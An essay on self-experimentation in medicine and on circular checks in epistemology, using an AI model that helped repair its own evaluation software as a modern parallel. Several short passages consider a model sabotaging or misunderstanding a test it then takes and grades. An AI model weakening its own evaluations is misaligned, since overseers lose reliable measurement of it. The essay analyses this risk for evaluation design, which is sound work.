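# Scientific self-experimentation and researchers who rely on the tools they are testing

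## What self-experiments and self-tested tools have in common

In a self-experiment, the researcher is also the subject. Researchers have swallowed germs and injected themselves with viruses, and one threaded a tube into their own heart. Software makers have a related practice called dogfooding, in which they use their own unfinished product for daily work to find its faults. The two practices developed separately, but they share a weakness as evidence, because the person or tool being tested also helps produce the result.

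The physician Barry Marshall believed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, played a part in stomach ulcers, which many doctors at the time doubted. He swallowed the bacterium, developed gastritis (an inflammation of the stomach lining) and treated it with antibiotics. The work won a Nobel Prize in 2005, according to *Self-censorship*, a review of the ethics of such experiments by Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025). A case that looks quite different comes from early 2026, when staff at the AI company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, help repair the software that was to test it (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

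Claude Opus 4.6 is a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions. A language model works as an agent when it carries out tasks with tools, for instance by editing files and running programs. Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure skill, and others measure alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. A developer usually publishes the results with the new model in a system card, a report on tests and safety findings. The system card for Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics ranging from programming exercises to attempts at sabotage.

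### Four roles in a test

Any test involves four jobs. A designer chooses the question and decides what result would answer it. An operator runs the procedure. A subject undergoes it, or an instrument takes the measurement. A judge reads the outcome and decides what it means. In a large drug trial, different people do these jobs, but Marshall and Claude each did several of them at once.

A researcher who experiments on herself knows what result to expect, and expectation affects how people respond. Patients who take a sugar pill they believe is a real drug often feel better, which doctors call the placebo effect. Researchers guard against it with a control group, subjects who get no treatment or a dummy one. If the control group improves just as much as the treated group, researchers can't credit the drug for the improvement. They also use blinding, hiding from the subject or the observer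 which condition they are testing, so that expectation cannot influence the report. A lone self-experimenter has no control group, and she cannot be blind to the doses unless a colleague prepares them.

When the subject of an experiment also judges the result, the only evidence may be self-report, which is a person's own statement of an effect rather than an outside measurement of it. For example, someone who drinks three glasses of wine to find out whether wine dulls judgement has to assess the effect using judgement that the wine may have dulled.

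Other overlaps in roles introduce bias after the data are in. A designer who also judges the result can adjust the standard once the result is known. When Max von Pettenkofer drank cholera bacteria in 1892 to dispute the germ's importance, he himself decided whether the illness that followed counted as cholera. An operator who also judges can repeat a run that looks wrong and keep one that looks right, often without noticing the pattern.

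The overlaps are much the same with tools, though less familiar. A language model that repairs an evaluation and then takes it is both operator and subject. A misaligned model could weaken the test on purpose, but the result can also mislead without any such intent. A model that misunderstands what a task requires may build the misunderstanding into the test and then pass it. If the developers also use the model as an AI grader (a language model that scores a model's output or behaviour), it may then mark the misunderstanding as correct.

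The overlap can make an experiment harder to believe, but it also makes the experiment easier to defend ethically. Pugh and colleagues argue that the self-experimenter's "dual role" weakens one of the usual worries about research on people, that the researcher will exert illegitimate control over the participant. An expert subject may also understand the risk unusually well. Marshall had a better idea of what the bacterium would do than the doctors who doubted its role in ulcers.

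Researchers who hold several roles can also give them to other people one at a time. For the safety decision on Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic measured dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a separate in-house team criticised the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer made the decision. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research, ran their own tests. This division of labour was real but incomplete, because the company ran most of the evaluations itself and the people who made the final decision led the company that wanted to release the model.

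### The driver and the fuel gauge

A person who fills several roles may get the right answer, but the test may be unable to reveal a wrong one. Philosophers have studied the purest form of this problem, the circular check, in which a test of a source's reliability depends on that same source. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, an example that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*.

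The standard modern case is Jonathan Vogel's (2000) example of a driver named Roxanne, which David Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) spreads over ten days. Roxanne cannot see into her fuel tank and does not remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Since this belief matches the reading, she notes that the gauge was right. On the second day the gauge reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes another success. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and Roxanne concludes that it is reliable.

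She would have recorded ten successes out of ten whether the gauge was perfect or had its wires crossed, so she has learned nothing about it.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it was more likely to occur with the hypothesis true than with it false. Roxanne's ten successes were certain whether or not the gauge was sound, so if she began by giving it an even chance of being sound, she should still give it an even chance. Suppose she instead checks the gauge with a dipstick each morning, and that the gauge can show four levels, which a broken gauge would show at random. The chance that a broken gauge matches the dipstick ten times running is one quarter to the tenth power, or about one in a million. Ten matches would then be very good evidence, at least against that kind of fault. The checks might still miss a gauge that goes wrong only when the tank is nearly empty.

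Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She starts with no good reason to think the gauge reliable, and she knows in advance that her results could only count in its favor, if they counted at all. Titelbaum holds that, except in some odd cases involving memory loss, no correct theory of justified belief can allow such an investigation, because an inquiry that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. His other example is a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he does not. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so he would be foolish to draw any conclusion from them, even if they all happened to be true.

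Roxanne can also test the gauge by driving. If the car stops on the motorway while the gauge reads half full, she has found a fault without relying on the gauge. Dogfooding depends on such events. A programmer who writes all day in her own unfinished text editor will notice when it loses a page, because she remembers the page. She is much less likely to notice an error in the editor's word count, unless she counts the words another way.

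A source's own output can sometimes reveal its erratic errors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed out that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, it would give us many contradictory beliefs and we would stop trusting it, but we would get no such warning if it were systematically wrong. Similarly, Roxanne would know something was broken if the gauge read full and then empty a second later. Repeating a self-experiment or asking a model the same question twice is therefore worthwhile, though it won't reveal an error that comes out the same every time.

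### Why some circularity is unavoidable

Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In his story the gauge works, and so do Roxanne's eyes and reasoning. Every step she takes therefore meets the theory's standard, and the theory seems to imply that she has knowledge she plainly lacks. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism, because any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable makes knowledge of its reliability too easy to get.

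The obvious remedy, trusting no source until it has been checked, has no starting point, because every check relies on a source that itself needs checking. Guido Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* presents a trilemma. We can accept that Roxanne's bookkeeping gives her knowledge. We can reject closure, the principle that someone who knows certain facts also knows what she can see follows from them, and say that Roxanne knows what the gauge reads and what is in the tank but not that the two match. Or we can demand that every source be checked first, but then we would know nothing.

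William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gives the best-known argument that we have to live with some circularity. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and I want to know whether your eyes can be trusted. I can look for myself, but then I rely on eyesight. I can set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photograph, and if a second instrument reads the photograph, someone has to read that instrument. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source, and he thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. He argues that if perception is in fact reliable, its record can still justify us in believing that it is. The circularity does not by itself defeat the argument, but it does make the argument useless against anyone who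 truly doubts perception.

Much of this reliance is excusable, since an experiment isn't flawed merely because a person read the dial. Marshall had to rely on his memory, and Anthropic's engineers have to rely on their reasoning.

Alston's argument does not excuse Roxanne, because a fuel gauge is not a basic source, and she could check the fuel level with a dipstick. Nor is a language model a basic source, so long as people can run the code it writes, look up its factual claims or have someone else test it. These checks may be slow and expensive, and a laboratory may decide to skip them, but it should then defend that decision as a way to save time and money. In later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that a crystal ball could pass the same test, because if crystal-gazing is reliable, its own record will show that it is. The argument therefore doesn't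 help tell good sources from bad ones, which is the purpose of testing an instrument.

It also fails when there is a specific reason for doubt. A man who suspects that he is colour-blind cannot settle the question by looking at some tomatoes and judging that they are red. Unlike Roxanne, who merely didn't know whether her gauge was reliable, he has a reason to distrust every colour judgement he might use to check. A laboratory with some evidence that a model is misaligned is in the same position, and it should give little weight to the model's own analysis of whether it is misaligned.

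Self-experimenters have the most trouble when they must rely on introspection. A doctor who reports that a drug eased her headache has no physical test for pain, and on Alston's account any such test would itself depend partly on introspection. Blinding solves much of this problem. A colleague can prepare identical capsules, some with the drug and some without, and the doctor can record her pain before she learns which she took. She still relies on introspection, but if she reports just as much pain after taking the drug as after taking the other capsules, the result counts against her theory.

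Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett defends, with qualifications, the view that her mistake comes on the first day, when she believes a gauge she has no reason to trust. Others think she may believe the gauge about the fuel, and object only when she uses those beliefs to conclude that the gauge is reliable. In the case of AI, both sides would reject using an unchecked model to certify itself, but they would disagree about whether a laboratory may use one for ordinary work.

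### When two checks share a mistake

The natural advice is to get an independent check, but Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what "independent" means here. A second instrument is not enough. Melchior points out that when someone tests one thermometer against another, both could be equally wrong. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch, for example, would agree with each other.

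Engineers and statisticians use the term "correlated error" for a mistake that two checks tend to make together, so that the second adds little to the first. For example, two reviewers read a program that contains 100 faults, and each misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 faults that the first missed, which leaves 4. If both miss the same faults, all 20 remain. If the second repeats half of the first reviewer's misses, 10 remain. The share of faults that escapes both reviewers is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the fraction of those misses that the second repeats.

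Adding reviewers does not help if they all share the same blind spot. If each reviewer misses 20 faults in 100, three independent reviewers would together let through fewer than 1, but three who miss the same faults would still let through 20.

Agreement between the reviewers is a poor guide to whether they share a blind spot, because they would hand in identical lists whether they had missed the same faults or found every fault. Independent reviewers would each list 80 faults, but only about 64 would appear on both lists, and the differences would warn a careful manager that there were more to find.

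Complete independence is rare. Some faults are harder to see than others, so even strangers tend to miss the same ones, and the 4% figure is usually too optimistic. People who trained together or who want the same result have more of these shared misses. Two copies of one language model may have many, and a model that reviews its own work is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. To measure the overlap, someone has to know of faults that the reviewers don't, for example by secretly planting some and counting how many both reviewers miss.

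## Doctors who tested on themselves before 1901

Doctors infected people on purpose long before they knew that germs cause disease. *History of Human Challenge Studies* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) dates the first fairly systematic trials to eighteenth-century England, where the chief aim was to protect people from a worse illness. Other doctors used the same method to find out what caused a disease or how a drug worked, and they often tested themselves first. Of the six such experiments that became famous, four led to a wrong conclusion and two led to a right one, with a researcher dying in each of those two.

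### Hunter's lancet

In the eighteenth century most doctors thought that gonorrhoea and syphilis were one disease. Gonorrhoea causes a discharge from the urethra, while syphilis begins with a sore called a chancre and later spreads through the body. The London surgeon John Hunter believed that a single poison caused both, producing a discharge on moist membranes and a sore on skin. If so, putting matter from a gonorrhoea patient under the skin should cause a chancre. In 1767 someone dipped a lancet in matter from a gonorrhoea patient and made two punctures in a man's penis. A chancre appeared, followed by signs of syphilis elsewhere in the body. Hunter published the case in 1786 as proof that the two diseases were the same.

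Hunter did not say who the man was, and historians dispute whether it was Hunter himself. Victorian doctors often assumed it was. In his 1881 address *Value of Experiment in Preventive Medicine*, John Simon thought it "not unlikely" that such experiments had shortened Hunter's life.

Hunter's experiment was flawed because the discharge contained more than one kind of germ, according to a recent history of *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the bacterium that causes gonorrhea. The patient who supplied it probably had both gonorrhea and syphilis, but nobody in 1767 could have detected the mixture. Hunter's theory predicted a chancre, but a mixed sample would also produce one if the diseases were separate.

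In *To the Editors of the Medical and Physical Journal* (1809), the London practitioner J. Edwards described repeating Hunter's experiment on himself in both directions. He put matter from a chancre into his urethra and within a day had what he took for gonorrhoea. After a cure he applied gonorrhoeal matter to his foreskin and got an ulcer, "though not much resembling that of a chancre". Edwards was "perfectly satisfied" by the first result, but repeating the experiment did not help much because, like Hunter, he did not know what other infections his patients had.

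Larger trials and better observation established that gonorrhoea and syphilis are different diseases. Benjamin Bell argued in 1795 that gonorrhoea usually stays where it starts, whereas syphilis progresses through the body. The French physician Philippe Ricord then drew on more than 2,500 inoculations of human subjects to support the distinction. A doctor who tests only one patient can be misled if that patient has both diseases, but most patients do not, so the difference becomes clear over thousands of trials. In 1853, sixty years after Hunter's death, a book review printed under *Bibliographical Notices* put the distinction first among Ricord's achievements.

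### Hahnemann and the bark

In 1790 the German physician Samuel Hahnemann was translating a textbook on drugs by the Scottish doctor William Cullen. Cinchona bark was the standard remedy for ague, the recurring fever of malaria, and Hahnemann was dissatisfied with Cullen's explanation of how it worked. According to an 1846 review of Hahnemann's *Organon der Heilkunst*, he took some of the bark while in perfect health and soon had symptoms resembling ague. He wondered whether the bark cured ague because it could produce a similar illness in a healthy body. This idea led to his principle that "like cures like", which became the basis of homeopathy.

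Hahnemann tested the bark only on himself and had nothing to compare the results with. Some people do run a fever after taking quinine, the bark's active drug, so he may have had a real but uncommon reaction. His expectations may also have influenced what he noticed. He had spent two years in Transylvania as a young man and apparently saw many cases of malaria there, according to *Homeopathy*, a critical account of the movement. He knew the symptoms well, so a chill or a fast pulse would easily have reminded him of the disease.

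Even a careful trial on healthy people would not have shown how cinchona bark treats malaria. The quinine in the bark kills malaria parasites in the blood, but Hahnemann was healthy, so he had none.

Before Samuel Hahnemann founded homeopathy, the Viennese physician Anton von Stoerck had proposed testing drugs first in animals, then in healthy people and finally in patients. *Against all odds*, a review of homeopathy's lasting popularity, traces both pharmacology and homeopathy to this proposal. The two fields separated because homeopaths did not think it important for independent researchers to repeat and confirm a result. An 1846 reviewer was more patient with homeopaths, and argued that doctors had no right to reject evidence just because homeopaths supplied it. That was fair, but by then the theory was half a century old and most of the evidence had come from homeopaths.

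### Brown-Séquard's injections

In 1889, Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, a distinguished physiologist aged 72, reported that he had recovered much of his youth. He believed that old men weaken partly because their testicles no longer supply something the body needs. He therefore crushed the testicles of dogs and guinea pigs in water, filtered the liquid and injected it under his skin ten times in three weeks. By his own account, he regained the strength he had had many years before, found mental work easy again and saw the most improvement in his bowel function.

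Brown-Séquard's experiment was better than Hahnemann's. He measured the strength of his limbs with a dynamometer for a week before the injections and for a month after they began. He also reported that extracts had improved three other men, aged 54, 56 and 68, while injections of water had done nothing for two more. But a man who thinks he has become stronger may pull harder on a dynamometer, and he also gets better at using it with practice. Two men are too few to show that water has no effect, and nobody secretly gave Brown-Séquard water in place of the extract, so his own case had no control.

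In *Brown-Séquard revisited* (2002), Cussons, Walsh and colleagues followed Brown-Séquard's recipe using the testicles of five dogs and measured the testosterone in the extracts. An average injection would have contained about 112 billionths of a gram. Brown-Séquard took five injections in the first three days, which would have given him about 186 billionths of a gram a day, whereas a healthy man produces about 6 thousandths of a gram a day. His dose was therefore about one thirty-thousandth of the normal amount, and even the richest of the five extracts would only have doubled it. The extracts contained so little because testicles release testosterone as they make it and store very little, and the hormone barely dissolves in water.

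Cussons and colleagues concluded that Brown-Séquard's improvement was "clearly a placebo effect". They did not test guinea pigs, but the same chemistry applies to them. Their measurement is stronger evidence against a hormonal effect than for a placebo effect, since practice and ordinary good and bad weeks may also have contributed. None of these explanations requires Brown-Séquard to have been dishonest. William Krauss, in his 1893 lecture *What the Newer Therapeutic Procedures Have Done for Neurology*, thought him "perfectly honest", though he counted the method among the failed wonders of the age.

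Brown-Séquard's reputation made his mistake more harmful. In October 1889 the New York doctor Henry Loomis wrote in *Study of Brown-Sequard Theory* that Brown-Séquard's standing entitled any theory of his to respectful consideration. By that month, according to the editorial *The Brown-Séquard “Elixir”*, incompetent imitators had given patients blood poisoning by injecting them with decaying matter. Its writer blamed the imitators and still called the treatment a real discovery. Doctors in Europe and North America went on to prescribe extracts of spleen, liver, spinal cord and other organs for several decades. The theory behind Brown-Séquard's injections was partly right, since the testicles do release a hormone into the blood, but the liquid he injected contained almost none of it.

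### Pettenkofer's drink

The German bacteriologist Robert Koch found a comma-shaped bacillus in cholera patients in Calcutta and announced in 1884 that he had grown it in pure culture. It was absent from patients whose diarrhoea had other causes. These findings met two of the four conditions Koch had laid down for proving that a germ causes a disease, according to *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae*. Another condition was that a pure culture should produce the disease in a healthy host, which a person could test directly by drinking one.

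In 1886 a medical journal's *Abstracts from Foreign Exchanges* called Max von Pettenkofer of Munich "a bitter enemy" of Koch's theory. Pettenkofer accepted that a germ was involved in cholera, but he held that an epidemic also required a local condition of the soil. On this view, the germ alone should be harmless in a town without that condition. In October 1892, aged 73, he swallowed bicarbonate of soda to neutralise his stomach acid and then drank a culture of the bacillus. He had diarrhoea for some days but did not become seriously ill. His assistant Rudolf Emmerich also drank some and became sicker, but recovered. Pettenkofer concluded that the bacillus by itself did not cause cholera.

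Pettenkofer had treated a weak negative result as a refutation. Most people infected with cholera bacteria have mild symptoms or none, so a mild illness was likely even if Koch was right. If one infected person in five became gravely ill, for example, two drinkers would both avoid grave illness about two times in three. Pettenkofer also had no way to show that he and Emmerich were susceptible to severe cholera that autumn.

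A grave illness might not have changed Pettenkofer's mind either. An article titled *Cholera* summarises an earlier exchange with his critics, in which he admitted that he could not say how dry or damp the ground had to be for an epidemic. Because y, the condition of the soil, was so loosely defined, he could have blamed a severe attack on the soil of Munich. This comes close to what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation.

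Other doctors drew the opposite conclusion from the diarrhoea. Stephen Paget (1904), in *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals*, quoted a 1900 textbook that said researchers in Munich and Paris who tested the germ on themselves had become ill enough to "indicate positively" that it causes disease. The textbook was right about the germ, though two or three cases of diarrhoea were weak evidence for either side. Paget thought that the great Hamburg epidemic, also in 1892, had ended the controversy.

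### Carrión's inoculation

Peruvian doctors knew of two diseases in the valleys of the Andes. Verruga peruana covers the skin with blood-filled warts, while Oroya fever causes a high temperature and severe anaemia and often kills. Daniel Carrión, a medical student in Lima, wanted to know how verruga began and whether it could pass from one person to another. In August 1885 he inoculated himself with fluid from a patient's wart. He fell ill with Oroya fever about three weeks later and died in October. Before his death he recognised that the warts and the fever had the same cause.

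Carrión was right that the fever and the warts are forms of the same disease, now called Carrión's disease. A single bacterium, probably spread by sand flies, causes both. The fever comes first and kills between 44% and 88% of untreated patients, according to *Bartonella bacilliformis*, a review of research on the germ. Survivors may develop the warts weeks or months later. Carrión developed the deadly fever after inoculating himself with fluid from a wart, the milder stage of the disease.

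This experiment had almost the same design as Hunter's. In both cases, matter from a patient with one disease produced another disease in one man, and the experimenter concluded that the two diseases were the same. Carrión was right and Hunter was wrong, but neither experiment could have shown this. Sand flies live in high valleys, from about 600 metres upward according to *Oroya Fever and Verruga Peruana*, and Lima lies well below that, so Carrión had the advantage that he was unlikely to have caught the fever from a fly. But the wart might still have contained two germs.

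The test in the other direction came in 1928 when, according to *Carrion's Disease*, a man named García Rosell accidentally inoculated himself with blood from a patient with Oroya fever. He had the fever, recovered and then developed warts.

### Noble fools

In May 1886, seven months after Carrión's death, a medical journal printed a short protest, *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, which named nobody. The writer called a man who inoculates himself with an unknown disease "a fool, albeit a noble one", and argued that doctors could experiment on the lower animals and had no more right to risk their own lives than their neighbours'.

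Simon had made the case for experimenting on animals more carefully in his 1881 address. He spoke with respect of doctors who had tried to give themselves plague or cholera, but he wanted research to take as few lives as possible. Experiments on a few dozen mice had been enough to suggest that sewage in drinking water was dangerous. The water companies of south London had in effect run the same experiment on half a million people during two cholera epidemics, and many thousands died.

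This argument applies only to diseases that animals can catch. Hunter had tried to give syphilis to animals and failed, and *Letters on Syphilis, No 2* reports that Ricord had failed too. Humans are the only known natural carriers of Carrión's disease, and nobody produced yellow fever in monkeys until 1927. For these diseases, doctors had to choose between experimenting on themselves and experimenting on other people.

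A doctor who experiments on himself at least avoids the charge of experimenting on people without their consent. In 1897 the Italian bacteriologist Giuseppe Sanarelli announced that he had found the bacterium that causes yellow fever, and he reported injecting it into five patients without their consent. Three died. According to *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever*, Pierce and Writer's collection of the original documents, the physician William Osler said that to do this without a man's permission "is not ridiculous, it is criminal".

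### The first yellow fever infections

In May 1900 the US Army appointed Walter Reed, James Carroll, Jesse Lazear and Aristides Agramonte, all doctors, to study infectious disease in Cuba, especially yellow fever. They first looked for Sanarelli's bacterium but did not find it in the blood of 18 patients or in 11 dead bodies.

Most experts thought yellow fever spread through soiled clothing and bedding. The Cuban physician Carlos Finlay had argued since 1881 that a mosquito carried it, and had performed 102 inoculations on volunteers to prove it, according to *Henry Rose Carter*, a biographical article. Few believed him, and Reed and colleagues thought he had not yet produced a clear case of the disease in which he could rule out every other source of infection.

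Finlay gave the commission mosquito eggs. Lazear hatched them, let the insects feed on yellow fever patients and then let them bite people who had never had the disease. The commission's members had agreed to take the same risk as their volunteers, and on 16 August Lazear let a mosquito bite him. He stayed well, and none of the first nine people bitten fell ill. Agramonte later recalled that Lazear's continued good health had discredited the mosquito theory "almost beyond redemption" in the members' eyes.

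On 27 August Carroll offered his arm to a mosquito that had refused to feed that morning and seemed likely to die. Twelve days earlier it had bitten a patient with severe yellow fever. Within four days Carroll was seriously ill with the disease, and he barely survived.

Carroll's illness did not prove that the mosquito had infected him, because he had been in other places where he might have caught yellow fever. Three days before the bite, he had spent half an hour in an autopsy room where Agramonte had opened the body of a yellow fever victim the previous day. Two days after the bite, he had visited a yellow fever hospital. He already felt tired by then, which made the hospital an unlikely source but also raised the possibility that he had been infected before the bite. The commission pointed out that a young soldier who regularly cleaned the autopsy room had stayed well. This was some evidence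 against the room as the source, but one healthy soldier was not enough to rule it out.

Lazear and Agramonte therefore needed someone who had not been exposed to the disease. On 31 August Private William Dean let the same mosquito and three others bite him, and five days later he fell ill. Dean had not left the army post for 57 days, except for one horseback ride on which he never dismounted. The doctor who diagnosed yellow fever did not know about the mosquitoes, which made this an early and possibly accidental use of blinding.

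Pierce and Writer call Dean's case the first truly controlled experimental case. It was much stronger evidence than Carroll's, but "controlled" overstates it. Dean was one man living on an open post of about 1,400 people, where other cases had occurred that summer, and the commission had no matched subject who was not bitten. A sceptic could also point to the nine people who had been bitten without falling ill.

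Lazear's death provided less evidence that mosquitoes carry yellow fever than people later supposed. On 13 September he was working in a yellow fever ward when a stray mosquito settled on his hand, and he let it feed. He fell ill five days later and died on 25 September. On his sickbed he told Carroll and Agramonte that he had not experimented on himself. The commission described the case as an accidental infection, because nobody knew the mosquito's exact species or what it had bitten before, and because Lazear had caught the disease in a room full of patients. The army order naming a coastal battery after him, reported in *News and Notes*, nevertheless credited him with "positively determining" that mosquitoes carry the disease.

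The harmless bite in August probably contributed to Lazear's death. He told his colleagues that it had led him to think he was somewhat immune. His conclusion was much like Pettenkofer's, and it rested on a test that could not have worked. The mosquito had fed on a patient with a very mild case, on the fifth day of the illness, when the patient's blood may no longer have been infectious, and it bit Lazear only ten days later. The commission later found that a mosquito needs about twelve days or more after feeding before it can pass on the disease.

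### The bedding hut and the divided room

Dean's case had persuaded the commission members in Cuba to stop testing on themselves even before Lazear fell ill. Reed, who had been in Washington during the first infections, never let an infected mosquito bite him. He wanted an experiment in which nobody could have caught the disease elsewhere, and on 20 November 1900 the commission opened a quarantined camp in an open field and named it after Lazear. Volunteers waited there long enough for any infection they had brought with them to appear. Staff took their temperature and pulse three times a day, and no volunteer who left could return.

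The first building tested the theory that soiled bedding spread yellow fever. Reed (1902), in *Recent Researches Concerning the Etiology, Propagation, and Prevention of Yellow Fever*, describes a small wooden hut, sealed against draughts, shuttered against sunlight and screened against mosquitoes. A stove kept it hot and the air stayed humid, so that nobody could blame the conditions if the men stayed well. A doctor and two soldiers unpacked boxes of sheets and blankets soiled with patients' vomit, urine and faeces, shook them to spread any contamination through the air, and slept among them for twenty nights. Two more men then slept in the nightclothes of yellow fever patients, and another two did the same on pillows covered with towels soaked in a patient's blood. Seven men slept in the hut over 63 days, and none fell ill.

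On its own, this negative result was inconclusive, like Pettenkofer's, because the men might have been immune. The commission later had infected mosquitoes bite two of them, and both promptly came down with yellow fever. This showed that the two men had been susceptible all along and that the bedding had not infected them.

In a second building, the researchers tested whether mosquitoes or something else in a room spread yellow fever. They divided the room with a wire screen that let air through but not mosquitoes, and released fifteen infected mosquitoes on one side. On 21 December John Moran, who had spent 32 days in quarantine, went in and let them bite him for half an hour. He returned for twenty minutes that afternoon and again the next day. On Christmas morning he had yellow fever. Two other men had been on the other side of the screen during each visit, and they went on sleeping there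 for eighteen nights. They stayed well although they had breathed the same air as Moran, which left the mosquitoes as the only difference that mattered.

Infected mosquitoes bit twelve volunteers in the camp that winter, and ten fell ill. The only other people there who caught yellow fever were those the researchers had injected with patients' blood. The trial also explained the early failures. Private John Kissinger was bitten on 20 and 23 November by a mosquito that had fed on patients at most two weeks earlier, and he stayed healthy. On 5 December he was bitten by five mosquitoes that had fed 15 to 21 days earlier, and he fell ill within four days, so immunity could not explain the first result. Finlay had probably been right about the mosquito for nineteen years but had often used it too soon after it fed on a patient.

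Injections of fresh or lightly treated blood from patients infected six of seven people, but blood that the researchers had heated for ten minutes infected none of the three people who received it. Serum that had passed through a filter fine enough to hold back all known bacteria still caused the disease, which explained why nobody had been able to find the germ under a microscope.

The best outside check came from Havana, where yellow fever had returned every year for 140 years. An earlier campaign to clean the streets had not stopped it. In February 1901 the army began to screen patients' rooms and kill mosquitoes nearby, and within ninety days the disease was gone. Travellers brought it back several times that summer, and the same measures ended each outbreak.

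All the volunteers whom the commission infected through mosquito bites recovered. But when the Havana physician Juan Guitéras tried to give 17 people a mild case and lasting immunity, eight fell ill and three died.

The commission asked for written consent and paid for it. In a contract that Pierce and Writer reprint, a Spanish immigrant named Antonio Benigno agreed to the experiments for $100 in gold, with another $100 if he caught yellow fever. If he died, the money would go to a person of his choice. The contract also stated that he could not possibly avoid infection while in Cuba. Newcomers to Havana were in real danger of catching the disease, but only 16 of about 1,400 people at the nearby army post had caught it that season.

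In October 1901 *The Yellow Fever Experiments in Havanna*, an article in a British medical journal, objected to payments of this kind. The writer was discussing a separate trial of a company's secret serum, in which a young Spaniard had died. He or she did not object to people accepting infection to protect themselves from something worse, but thought it time to protest when "men sell their living bodies for experiment". The objection applied equally to Benigno's contract.

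## How self-observation misled researchers, and the start of blind testing

The yellow fever commission could check its volunteers with a thermometer, but researchers who ask whether a drug gives people energy, or whether a faint light has grown brighter, often have to rely on what someone reports feeling or seeing. People who observe their own responses may perceive an effect because they expect one, or the thing under study may change their judgement, as the three glasses of wine might. Blinding can prevent errors caused by expectation, but it does much less for an observer whose judgement has changed.

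### Cocaine in the 1880s

In the early 1880s a German doctor named Aschenbrandt gave cocaine to tired soldiers without telling them. According to *Cocain*, a note in a medical journal of April 1885, a dose of about a sixth of a grain (11 milligrams) quickly removed their fatigue, and they could go on for hours without hunger or thirst. The soldiers' expectations could not explain this, but Aschenbrandt's might, because he knew who had taken the drug. He also took some himself, in coffee, at three in the morning after a sleepless night. He then marched all day and felt neither hungry nor tired, though the coffee may have helped. He concluded that cocaine fed the nerves and had no harmful after-effects.

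Other doctors were enthusiastic too. *Cocoa*, another note from the same month, passed on a recommendation of coca extract for patients who had just given up alcohol. The drug company Parke, Davis had supplied the extract.

Sigmund Freud, then a young doctor in Vienna, read Aschenbrandt's report and began taking cocaine in 1884. It cheered him up and helped him work. His paper *On Coca*, published that summer, praised the drug and recommended it for weaning patients off morphine. He had taken it repeatedly without craving more, and he treated this as evidence that it was safe. But he had swallowed modest doses over a few months. His friend Ernst von Fleischl-Marxow, a physiologist addicted to morphine, took cocaine on Freud's advice, began injecting large amounts and became dependent on it as well. Freud may have described his own experience accurately, but he could infer little from it about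 how the drug would affect someone already addicted to morphine.

The American surgeon William Halsted asked a question better suited to self-experiment. From late 1884 he and his colleagues in New York injected cocaine near one another's nerves to see whether it would numb the parts of the body those nerves served. It did, and surgeons still use the method with safer drugs. Anyone could confirm the numbness with a pin, so the finding did not depend on Halsted's judgement. But he relied on his judgement to control his own use of the drug, and he and several of the others became addicted. In September 1885 he published an article on cocaine so rambling that its first sentence is almost impossible to follow. He later became a famous professor of surgery at Johns Hopkins University, but depended on morphine for much of his life.

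In 1888 a young Texas physician died while testing cocaine on himself and recording its effects. *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, a notice in a medical journal, reports that he shot himself, supposedly in a temporary mania caused by the drug. That explanation was a guess, but a researcher who is alone with a mind-altering drug may lose the ability to notice that the experiment has gone wrong and stop it.

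### The Concord prison study

In February 1961 the Harvard psychologist Timothy Leary and his colleagues began giving prisoners psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms. They hoped the insights it produced would help the men stay out of prison after their release. *A New Behavior Change Program Using Psilocybin* (Leary, Metzner and colleagues, 1965) describes the treatment, which 32 inmates of a prison in Concord, Massachusetts, completed. Small groups met twice a week for six weeks, and each man took the drug in at least two all-day sessions. The prisoners usually started with 20 or 30 milligrams, and one of the group leaders took 5 to 10 milligrams with them to win their trust. The researchers also thought a leader who had never taken psilocybin could not understand the prisoners' reactions and might make them anxious.

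The leaders therefore ran some of the sessions while under the influence of the drug. Shortly before he died in 1996, Leary recalled one in which he felt like a spider with the whole group caught in his web. He was ashamed of the feeling, collapsed, and came round on a cot with the prisoners looking at him. Doblin recounts the story in his follow-up study, *Dr. Leary's Concord Prison Experiment* (1998).

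To show that the treatment worked, Leary counted how many of the men went back to prison instead of relying on his own impressions. He and his colleagues called this measure "a completely objective behavioral index". By January 1963, 28 of the men had been out for an average of ten months, and 32% of them had returned. Leary compared this with an expected rate of 56% and announced that psilocybin had cut the rate nearly in half.

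The 56% came from a study by two members of Leary's own team, Ralph Metzner and Gunther Weil. They had traced 311 men released from Concord in 1959, and 56% had returned within thirty months. The longer people have been out of prison, the more time they have had to go back, so Leary should have used the rate at ten months, which he could have read from a graph in the study. When Doblin used that rate, the apparent benefit almost vanished.

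| Comparison | Men who took psilocybin | Men released in 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Leary's comparison | 32% returned after about 10 months | 56% returned after 30 months |
| Doblin's comparison at 10 months | 32% | 34.3% |
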